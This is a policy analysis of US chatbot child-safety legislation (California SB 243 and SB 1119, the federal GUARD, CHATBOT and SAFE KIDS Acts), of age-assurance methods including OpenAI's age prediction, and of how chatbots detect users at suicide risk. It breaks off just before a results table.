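Every chatbot law contains a definition that determines which companies it binds. A loose definition does little harm when the law only requires operators to display a crisis line, because a company covered by accident can easily add one. But when a law bars children from a product, the same wording can determine whether a 15-year-old may use ChatGPT for homework.

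### Two ways to define a companion

The California Legislature's SB 243, enacted as *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. An AI system with a natural-language interface qualifies if it gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over several interactions. The definition does not depend on how a company advertises the product, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, outside the listed exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not settle whether the law covers it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes New York's law as slightly narrower because its definition also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start a conversation unprompted.

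California exempts three kinds of product:

- bots that companies use only for customer service, technical support, internal research and similar business tasks
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-assistant speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

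The federal ban on AI companions for minors has defined "companion" in two ways so far. As Senator Hawley introduced it in October 2025, the US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) covered chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic conversation. A company could have argued that it had designed its chatbot for something else, such as helping with homework. The Judiciary Committee replaced this wording with a test of how the chatbot behaves. Under the amended text, an "AI companion" must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. It must also meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that it persistently suggests affection or attachment, or engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or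 a social entity.

The GUARD Act exempts software that gives only "contextualized replies" and also cannot discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose. It does not define contextualized replies. The US Senate's SAFE KIDS Act, a milder bill, uses the same two phrases but joins them with "or", so meeting either condition is enough. A company could therefore claim the exemption by arguing that every reply from a language model is contextualized, since the model processes the conversation before replying. A court would probably reject a reading that left the law with no effect, but changing "or" to "and" would remove the argument.

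### Five products under both definitions

Both definitions clearly cover role-play apps such as Character.AI, which offer lasting characters that can act as friends or partners.

General-purpose assistants are much harder to classify. A legislative analysis of California's 2025 bill, *SB 243*, contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with platforms that openly market companionship, and a company could cite this as a sign that lawmakers did not have assistants in mind. The bill's text gives that argument less support, because it has no exemption for assistants and its exemption for productivity tools covers only bots with no other use. Assembly staff concluded in 2026 that general-purpose models can be companions. According to the California Assembly, the July version of SB 1119 kept the same definition, so the same question arises under the newer law.

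Under the GUARD Act, whether a chatbot counts as a companion seems to depend on the conversation. An assistant that explains quadratic equations is not a companion. But if the same student writes that she cries every night, and the assistant answers warmly and asks about it the next day, the bill's words about emotional disclosures fit it fairly well. The bill does not make clear whether such conversations turn the whole product into a companion. If they do, OpenAI would have to verify every ChatGPT user's age and exclude all minors. Otherwise, it could give teenagers a version that steers away from emotional subjects. That version might comply with the ban, but it would be badly suited to a teenager in crisis, because OpenAI's lawyers would have reason to prefer a reply that gives a phone number and ends the subject.

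Another example is a tavern keeper in a fantasy game. If the developer writes all the character's lines in advance, neither definition applies. If a language model writes them, SB 243 exempts the character only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or anything else unrelated to the game. This gives the developer a reason to block those subjects completely, so a child who mentions self-harm may get a reply that ignores it. The GUARD Act would probably also exempt a character with the same limits. A character that travels with the player for weeks, talks about anything and acts as a loyal friend would probably count as a companion under that Act.

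Customer service bots are mostly exempt from California's SB 243. Before Newsom signed it, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill's definition might capture website chatbots and virtual assistants. The risk is greatest for a shop that gives its bot a personality and lets it chat about other things, since the exemption covers bots used "only" for customer service. The GUARD Act would not treat such a bot as a companion unless it simulated a relationship or an emotional interaction, but the bill's rules for all chatbots would still apply. The bot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is AI, and that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Even a bank's chatbot would have to say that it provides no financial services if it could also discuss unrelated topics.

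A law that bans children from using certain chatbots needs a more careful definition of them than a law that only requires safeguards. Suppose a company sells a plush bear that runs on a language model, remembers a child's name and tells her that it missed her. California's exemption for speakers would not apply, because the bear sustains a relationship and provokes emotion, so the company would need a crisis protocol and the other safeguards in the law. The GUARD Act does not mention toys, but the bear would almost certainly count as an AI companion under it. Nobody under 18 could then use the bear, which would end the market for it.

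### The fight over exemptions in the states

A short exemption can exclude a large product from a law, and critics accuse technology companies of seeking such exemptions. *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, compares bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with the one that Oregon had just passed. The seven bills have much the same structure and require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, measures against replies that prompt suicidal thoughts, and extra protections for minors. But the six later bills differ from Oregon's in ways that mostly favor companies.

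All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service. Meta offers its assistant inside Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google has built Gemini into its search engine and email, so this wording could have exempted some of the chatbots that children encounter most often. Some exemption of this kind is reasonable, since a recipe website with a small chat window should not need a suicide protocol. But an exemption based on where a chatbot appears also covers a companion chatbot inside a social network. SB 243 instead exempts chatbots according to their use.

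The bills also restricted lawsuits by injured users, and the strictest left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI rules, told Transformer that attorneys general often lack the staff for this work.

The most difficult dispute is over what a company must know about a user before the rules for children apply. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Arizona's rules covered only account holders who were minors, so they would not have protected a child who used a free chatbot without registering. Jaisimha called such wording a "technical loophole". The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had nearly the opposite complaint, that Hawaii's wording could push companies to verify everyone's age or collect too much data about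 how people behave. Both objections have some force. If the rules apply only once a company knows a user's age, it has a reason not to find out, but requiring it to find out means collecting information from adults as well.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, described a familiar method in which lobbyists supply whole bills and use other groups to make the support look local. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers provision by provision and has been "consistent on what they want to see".

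The six bills depart from Oregon's text at the same points and largely in the same direction, which suggests a common source. Similar wording alone would prove little, because legislatures often copy one another. Google supported three of the bills, so it is a plausible source, but its support does not show who wrote the exemptions. Six months later, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were still seeking such exemptions.

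Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that weak laws would be worse than a delay, because legislators would "feel like they did their job" and move on. Five of the six states did enact companion chatbot laws in 2026, including Nebraska, whose bill had looked dead in March. The laws did not always keep the wording that critics had attacked. Colorado's law requires operators to estimate users' ages, which goes well beyond a rule that depends on what an operator already knows.

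### Four bills in Congress

In Washington, the main disagreement is over children's access. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a system in which parents decide. The SAFE KIDS Act would let children use chatbots, but only after companies assess and reduce the risks. The CHAT Act 2.0 would impose duties by tier of risk. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would require safeguards for parents and prohibit romantic interactions with children.

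| Bill and sponsors | Who may use what | Duties and enforcement | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) and 18 others | No AI companions for anyone under 18 | Age verification for every companion user; civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation; criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offense | On the Senate calendar since May 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act: Cruz (R), Schatz (D), Curtis (R), Schiff (D) | Under 13 only through a family account; teens with a parent's consent | Most protective settings by default; no targeted advertising with minors' data; federal auditors report on compliance | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee, August 2026 |
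| SAFE KIDS Act: Curtis (R), Schiff (D) | Open to minors, with every user treated as a child until verified as an adult | Risk assessments, crisis protocol, parental settings and yearly independent audits; Federal Trade Commission penalties of $1,000 or $10,000 per violation per user | Introduced June 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0: Kim (D), Husted (R) | Open to minors, with safeguards for parents | Duties by tier of risk; no encouragement of self-harm; no romantic interaction with children | Introduced July 2026 |

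The GUARD Act's criminal section is separate from its ban and applies to every chatbot, including assistants. It would be an offense to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The same would apply to a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. The punishment would be a fine, with no prison term. Recklessness matters because companies rarely intend such replies. To prove it, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, and they could use its internal test results as evidence.

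The Judiciary Committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 but narrowed the bill in several ways. The offense originally covered chatbots that encouraged or promoted suicide to anyone, including adults. The first text also required an account and an age check for every chatbot. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts, so an adult with a ChatGPT account would have lost access until they proved their age. The amended bill applies the freeze only to companions, so the definition of a companion now determines which adults must prove their age as well as which products children lose.

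The CHATBOT Act's parental controls would depend on whether a provider knows a user's age. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, a provider would have to require a family account for a user it knows is under 13, and get a parent's consent before a user it knows is a teenager could open an account. Parents could limit time, turn off notifications, disable rewards or badges, and block payments. A teenager could also have an account outside the family system, but its settings would stay fixed at the most protective level. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* explains that the bill would also require reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from materially assisting suicide. Many children enter a false birth date, and the parental controls would not protect them if the provider never learned their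 age.

The SAFE KIDS Act reverses this default. A provider would have to treat every user as a child until it had verified that the user was an adult, so it would not benefit from not knowing a user's age. It would have to assess the risks before offering a chatbot to children, before releasing any materially different version, and every year. Each assessment would have to consider how risks vary with age, whereas the GUARD Act applies the same rule to a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old. The SAFE KIDS penalties appear much smaller than the GUARD Act's, but they are charged for each affected user. If a company left out one required safeguard and a million children used the product, the penalty would be $1 billion.

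Some of these bills are compatible. Curtis and Schiff sponsor two of them, and Congress could combine parents' accounts with risk assessments. Combining either with a ban on companions would be harder, unless the ban covered role-play apps and the other rules covered assistants. That would again require a definition that separates role-play apps from assistants.

All four bills will lapse unless they become law by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reported in August that the package containing family accounts still faced significant hurdles, mainly because of the dispute with the House over a duty of care. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Cruz will therefore lose the chairmanship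 of the Commerce Committee, which he used to advance the CHATBOT Act. Each bill has a Democratic sponsor who could reintroduce it, and 13 of the GUARD Act's 20 sponsors are Democrats. Lau and colleagues expect that states may still move faster than Congress, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

### The case for keeping children out

Supporters of a ban think the relationship itself is dangerous. The GUARD Act's findings describe chatbots that manipulate emotions and exploit the vulnerabilities of children who are still developing. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group involved in lawsuits against chatbot companies, says users become emotionally entangled with chatbots because companies design them to talk like people, comply too readily and compliment users. If this is right, filters can solve only part of the problem. They can stop sexual messages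 and dangerous instructions, but they would let through a friendly message asking a lonely 13-year-old about her day, and many such messages might keep her from making friends.

A ban is also easier to check, because an investigator can find out in an afternoon whether an app admits a 14-year-old, while a dispute over whether its safeguards were reasonable could take years. Supporters also doubt that companies will restrict children's access voluntarily. The Tech Justice Law Project complained that Google announced plans to open Gemini to children under 13, through its Family Link parental controls, the same week it appeared in court as a defendant in a case about chatbot harms.

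The argument gets some support from a decision by Character.AI, the company with perhaps the most experience of teenagers and companion chatbots. On October 29, 2025, one day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, the company said that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit. It also announced new age checks. Minors could still use its characters to make videos and stories. The company said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked perfectly, a concern close to the supporters' own argument.

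The decision is weaker evidence about how well a ban works. Character.AI faced several lawsuits from families and had strong reasons to limit its liability, whatever it believed about the harm. It also gave up less than it might seem, because fewer than 10% of its users had reported being under 18, though some minors had surely given a false age. We also don't know what happened to the teenagers who left. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have moved to an app with fewer protections. The most useful lesson for legislators may be that Character.AI restricted one way of using its characters and kept others, which avoids having to decide whether an entire product is a companion.

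### The case for access with safeguards

Opponents of a ban argue that it would deprive children of a useful tool. The CHATBOT Act's sponsors say that chatbots can help with learning, research and creativity, and most teenagers who use them do so for ordinary purposes. A ban would also take chatbots away from teenagers who have nobody else to talk to, without giving them a counselor. ITIF objects that legislators have copied rules, including blanket bans, that did not work well for social media. It also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is costly for companies and still fails to protect children.

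Coverage is also a problem that neither side has solved. A ban on chatbots marketed as companions would have covered the app that Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta used, but not the one that Adam Raine used. A ban broad enough to include ChatGPT would also remove the tool that many teenagers use for schoolwork. Safeguards don't require this choice, because a rule about dangerous answers can cover every chatbot with little effect on someone asking about algebra. But they depend on companies building protections that keep working in long conversations.

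Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, even though the Senate had narrowed it considerably. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), senators had removed several provisions and types of product that drew opposition, leaving only companion chatbots that could foreseeably engage in the worst behavior. In his veto message, Newsom warned of an unintended ban. He also argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping them away from it.

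The disagreement was about the words "foreseeably capable". Suppose a company tests its chatbot in 100,000 simulated conversations with children and finds that it encourages self-harm in one of them. The company can now foresee the failure, so AB 1064, read literally, would have barred it from offering the chatbot to any child in California, even if the chatbot was far safer than its competitors. Supporters could answer that negligence law has used foreseeability for more than a century, and that judges do not demand perfection. But a company would have learned how judges interpreted the law only after releasing its product. Many companies would probably have excluded minors to be safe, as Newsom predicted.

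California's governor signed SB 243 on the same day as the veto. The law lets minors use companion chatbots but requires operators to disclose that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This leaves the decision to families, most of whom have little information to base it on.

SB 1119 was the legislature's second attempt. Its early drafts required risk assessments and independent audits, according to the bill summaries on CalMatters' *Digital Democracy* page for SB 1119 (2026). A later draft added a general duty to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of listed harms to a minor. This duty was more forgiving than a test of what a chatbot is capable of, because a rare failure might be reasonable if the company had worked hard to prevent it. The official summary of the final law does not mention the duty. From July 2027, operators must document a risk assessment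 before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits of child safety. Auditors can verify these steps more easily than a court can decide which risks are unreasonable, but a company could complete the paperwork without making its chatbot much safer.

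## Working out which users are children

Most safeguards for minors, including a ban on companion chatbots, only work if the operator can tell a 15-year-old from a 25-year-old. Age assurance means any way of doing this, from asking for a birth date to inspecting a passport. Stricter methods are harder to fool, but they collect more information about every user.

### Five methods

The simplest method is to ask users for their birth date when they open an account. This reveals little about them, but a 12-year-old can get around it by entering an earlier year. Federal law gives companies little reason to go further. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts what a general-audience service may collect from a child under 13 only if the company actually knows the child's age, so the rule usually doesn't apply when a child enters a false date.

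California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, moves the question from the app to the device. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Assembly gave the law final approval 77-0 in 2025 and accepted amendments to it, in a bill called AB 1856, by 69-0 in August 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text, under which the system works as follows:

1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the company behind its operating system, such as Apple or Microsoft, asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user. The person answering is supposed to be an adult or the user's parent.
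2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the band from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

The chatbot company receives no name or birth date through this system. But nobody checks the original answer, so a teenager who sets up a phone alone can claim to be 30. The age band describes only the device's main user, so it will be wrong for a child who borrows a parent's tablet. The law excuses companies from liability in that case. A child who uses a chatbot only through a web browser sends no age signal. Lawmakers had planned to include browsers and websites but dropped the idea after civil liberties groups objected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation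 acknowledged this in a letter withdrawing its opposition to AB 1856 (EFF, 2026).

Age prediction requires nothing from the user. A company trains a classifier on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, then uses it to estimate from patterns of use whether other account holders are teenagers or adults. The company already holds this data but is using it for a new purpose. Prediction tends to fail for new accounts with little history and for people whose habits are unusual for their age, such as a teacher who spends the evening on seventh-grade homework.

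For a face estimate, the user takes a live selfie and software estimates their age from it without needing to identify them. An outside firm such as Yoti or Persona usually handles the image. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even good software was off by about three years on average, enough to mistake a 17-year-old for an adult. ITIF notes that accuracy varies with image quality, age, gender and region of birth, and cites a success rate of 99.3% for Yoti on 13- to 17-year-olds. Yoti has counted an estimate as a success if it puts the teenager under 25. A service using that cutoff would stop nearly every teenager, but it would also send most 20-year-olds to a second check.

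An identity document is the most reliable evidence of age. The user uploads a photo of a license or passport, and the checking firm reads the birth date and compares the picture with a selfie. A teenager can still get past the check with a convincing fake, and some adults have no government ID. A leak of ID data is also more damaging than a leak of other evidence of age. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals about age.

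### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI first predicts a user's age, and uses faces and documents for appeals. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, from January 2026, adds the user's stated age to this list. The prediction can override the stated age, so entering an adult's birth date does not guarantee the adult version. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has too little information, it applies the protections for teenagers.

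Predictions change as the system gathers more data, so it may move an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year into ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra limits on sensitive content. The account stays open, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify. Persona, a separate company, handles the verification and asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. Verification is the main way to opt out of prediction, so users who dislike the profiling have to give Persona a selfie or ID instead.

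The opposite mistake, treating a teenager as an adult, is harder to correct. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the account holder can complete the verification, so a parent who notices the mistake cannot fix it. A teenager who prefers the adult version has no reason to verify their age. OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to flag too many people, since it shows no ads to users it treats as minors.

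OpenAI's help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only figure is secondhand, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from early 2026 that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The same report put ChatGPT's underage users at about 100 million a week, so 12% would be about 12 million. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. We also don't know how many adults it was classifying as minors at the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who considered the demand for proof an invasion of privacy, but these complaints don't show how common the error was.

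A more recent test found the system too lenient. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this. This can happen because the model that writes the replies is separate from the one that predicts age. Test accounts lack a real teenager's habits and history, so the test doesn't measure how many teenagers the system treats as adults.

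Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* compares ChatGPT's system with its closest precedent. YouTube, which Google owns, estimates age from what people search for and watch and from how old the account is, and it also lets adults appeal. Character.AI combines its own prediction model with Persona's checks. An adult it mistakes for a minor loses access to open-ended chat, while ChatGPT gives a flagged adult a more limited version. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be adults. It said in December 2025 that it flags accounts for review when users say they are under 18, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. A rule like that would have caught the Institute's testers, but it can't catch a teenager who never mentions their age.

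### What moving the threshold does

An age predictor's threshold affects how many minors it misses and how many adults it wrongly flags. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If its age predictor catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. Those adults make up a third of the 135,000 people it flags. The table compares these results with those for a lower and a higher threshold. All the rates are invented for illustration.

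| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| High | 75% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the system restricts more adults for each additional minor it catches. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 15,000 more minors and restricts 36,000 more adults, or about 2.4 adults for each additional minor. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only 7,000 more minors and restricts another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each additional minor. At the low threshold, the system flags more adults than minors because there are nine times as many adults.

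Whether 13 adults per minor is too many depends on what happens to those adults. A company could reasonably accept the low threshold if they get a somewhat more cautious chatbot and can appeal with a selfie, but it is much harder to defend if they lose access until they show a passport.

Appeals reduce the harm to adults but introduce new errors. If half of the 45,000 adults wrongly flagged at the middle threshold appeal, 22,500 people have to submit a selfie or a document. Some correctly flagged minors will also appeal. If 20,000 of them submit a selfie and the software wrongly passes 5%, another 1,000 minors reach the adult version.

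### What a company has to know

California's SB 243 imposes its duties toward minors only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and the law does not define "knows". ZwillGen, a law firm, calls this the age determination problem. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that whether an operator "knows" may depend on what information it collects, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

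AB 1043 partly closes this gap by treating a developer who receives the signal as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range. Another chatbot bill, analyzed by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, uses the same phrase, so a signal would also trigger that bill's duties. Developers must request the signal. The original text of the bill, given in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), lets the state attorney general seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, and the amendments left these amounts unchanged.

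If a developer has "clear and convincing" information of its own that a user's age differs from the signal, the law requires it to rely on that information instead. The law's examples are ages that an account holder has supplied, such as the age a parent enters for a child's subaccount. It is unclear whether a user's remark about being 13 would qualify, since people joke and role-play with chatbots. A predictor's flag would probably not be enough at the middle threshold in the earlier example, where one flag in three is wrong, but a more certain prediction might be. That gives companies a reason not to study their users closely, because doing so could create duties that a competitor avoids by accepting whatever age the device reports.

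SB 1119, the newer California law, drops the word "knows". According to the final text published by CalMatters (2026), an operator can determine ages through the AB 1043 signal or, where that is impossible, use the standard in California's law on addictive social media feeds, which requires a reasonable determination that a user is not a minor. This standard would presumably apply to a browser user who sends no signal. The operator can instead skip age assurance and give everyone the protections meant for children. Adults would then face default limits on time and memory until the company actually knew they were adults. A small companion app might choose this to avoid handling age data, but OpenAI seems unlikely to limit adults to two hours of ChatGPT a day.

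Operators must also publish a general description of how they comply with the age rules, but the law does not require them to publish error rates. The law also repeals SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the repeal, so those duties appear to lapse in January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin.

The federal GUARD Act would require much stronger proof of age for companion chatbots. According to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026), a company could use government ID or another method that "reliably and accurately" determines whether a user is an adult, but not a self-reported birth date. California's signal would probably fail this test too, because the device only passes on a self-reported age. Prediction might also fail if it missed close to 12% of minors. The CHATBOT Act, by contrast, states that it does not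 require age verification, which its sponsors treat as a privacy concern. It would therefore miss most children who lie about their age. Nhando reports that minors in the lawsuits allegedly got access this way.

### Objections to checking everyone

Privacy advocates object that these checks require adults to hand over personal data. ITIF argues that ID checks force people to reveal who they are to use a service, and shut out adults who have no ID or want to remain anonymous. Anonymity matters more for a chatbot than for many websites, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, sexuality and their own despair. A man who is ashamed of his suicidal thoughts may not type them into an account he has just linked to his driver's license. Companies can reduce the privacy risk by having a separate firm do the check and delete the images, as OpenAI does, but users still have to trust both companies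 to keep their promises.

EFF accepts that AB 1043 does not require age verification but still considers the law unconstitutional on free-expression grounds, because it has companies sort people by age and then block young people from lawful speech. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because it concerned material that states may keep from minors, and most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a 15-year-old to read.

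Supporters of California's approach reply that an age band reveals very little. Senator Padilla's office describes the signal as "privacy protective". In *Examining California's Digital Age Assurance Act*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, calls the law a meaningful first step that limits data exposure and gives businesses more certainty about compliance, though it says the law could be improved. The amended law also forbids anyone to request the signal unless a law requires them to. These points answer the privacy objection well, but they don't address EFF's complaint about what companies do with the age band once they have it.

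ITIF proposes a "child flag" that would collect even less. Congress would require operating systems to offer a setting that marks a device's user as underage, which parents could switch on during setup or at any time afterward. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users. Adults would not have to do or disclose anything, whereas AB 1043 requires operating systems to request every main user's age. The proposal also covers websites, which AB 1043 does not.

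The flag's weakness is that it treats everyone as an adult unless a parent acts. Only about half of parents told Pew that their teenager used a chatbot, and a parent who doesn't know has little reason to look for the setting. Under AB 1043, whoever sets up the device is at least asked the user's age. A flag that websites can read also creates a risk, because someone looking for children could run a site that reads it. Congress could forbid such uses, as California does for its signal, but such a person is unlikely to obey.

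## Recognizing that a user may be at risk

An operator that knows a user is 15 still has to work out whether that user is in danger, and it has little to go on except typed messages. It can't see that a user looks exhausted or has stopped spending time with friends, as a school counselor might. Some of the messages come from people who have told nobody else that they are struggling.

### From a message to an alert

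When a user tells a chatbot that everyone would manage fine without them, at least two systems may process the message: the chatbot itself and a classifier that runs alongside it. Anthropic says that on Claude.ai, a small model scans active conversations for possible suicidal ideation. When it flags one, a banner points the user to helplines in their country. Because the chatbot and the classifier are separate, one may handle a message well when the other does not.

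Real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, show how much the second system adds. *Beyond Simulations* used a language model to search 10,000 random sessions from September 2025 four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model flagged 576 sessions at least once, and Ash's classifier had caught 300 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 276 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45. The chatbot had still given the user a crisis line in 42 of those 45. If all 300 of the classifier's detections were genuine, there were 345 known cases and the classifier caught 87% of them. In three cases, the classifier missed the risk and the chatbot fell short of the full response. The search may also have missed some sessions, so the true rates are probably a little worse.

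Operators set different thresholds for different actions. Anthropic deliberately makes its banner easy to trigger, and an unnecessary one distracts most people only briefly. Under the company's published protocol, the banner also appears for fiction that centers on suicide, and the detection systems look for users who want to help someone else in distress. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The company says such models apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Human review requires stronger evidence, and OpenAI uses it before alerting a trusted contact, an adult the user has chosen in advance. Its monitoring software must first detect a serious safety concern, and a small team of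 trained people then reviews the situation.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a slower method used by Sona, a mental health chatbot. After each conversation ends, a classifier built on Claude Opus 4.7 evaluates the whole transcript. It also receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but these cannot trigger an alert without evidence in the current one. A clinician then decides how serious the risk is. Waiting until the end gives the classifier the most context, but the user has already left by the time it runs.

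OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of these systems give scores for the chatbots' replies but not for the classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how many people at risk the classifiers miss. Reply scores are a poor substitute, because a chatbot can recognize the risk and still reply badly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

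### Why indirect signs are harder

Chatbot products have failed to respond reliably even to plain statements of intent to self-harm, which should be the easiest sign of risk to recognize. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, soon after its launch in January 2026. Its crisis alerts appeared inconsistently even when simulated users described specific plans to harm themselves, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* from Becker's Behavioral Health.

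Many people at risk never say so plainly. A teenager who writes that a chemistry test made them want to die is nearly always joking, but a teenager who means it may use the same words. Someone writing a story about a suicidal character may like dark fiction, or may find it easier to talk about a character than about themselves. Slang and abbreviations can also be ambiguous. In one of the three Ash sessions that did not get the full response, the difficulty was an unclear use of "SH", a common abbreviation for self-harm. Settling the meaning in each of these cases requires evidence from outside the sentence.

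Training data makes risk harder to recognize because researchers have mostly built their collections from public forums such as Reddit, where people post because they want help. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) argues that people are more ambiguous and conflicted in private, and offers more than 1,200 simulated test cases to fill the gap. A model can also detect a sign of risk without concluding that the user is at risk, as Mock and colleagues found when they examined chatbots' saved reasoning.

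The order of messages matters too. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* contrasts two conversations. In one, a person explains what self-harm does for them and gradually begins to name alternatives. In the other, small talk drifts toward questions about methods, though no single message would raise concern on its own. A filter that scores each message separately would flag the first person, who is getting better, and miss the second.

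A user may get worse without any dangerous text appearing in the conversation. The viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points to lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people. A classifier that scores only words would miss these signs, but an operator could see from its records that someone had been chatting until 4 a.m. every night.

OpenAI has tried to connect signs of risk that are spread over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. If a user describes despair on Monday, ChatGPT can take the note into account when the user asks an ambiguous question on Thursday. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and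 by 39% across separate ones. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

### Tests of detection in long conversations

Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, tested whether models could identify when a risk appears. They had GPT-5 turn real Reddit posts into 600 conversations of about 15 turns each, and varied how early the crisis appeared. Four mental health professionals then labeled every turn, marking an "Alert" at the first ambiguous sign of a crisis and a "Confirm" where its type became explicit. The types included suicidal ideation, self-harm and several kinds of abuse. The labels also recorded whether the crisis was past or ongoing.

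The researchers scored models with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of a model's flags that are right, and recall (R), the share of real cases that it flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a model that flags everything scores badly despite perfect recall. The table gives F1 out of 100.

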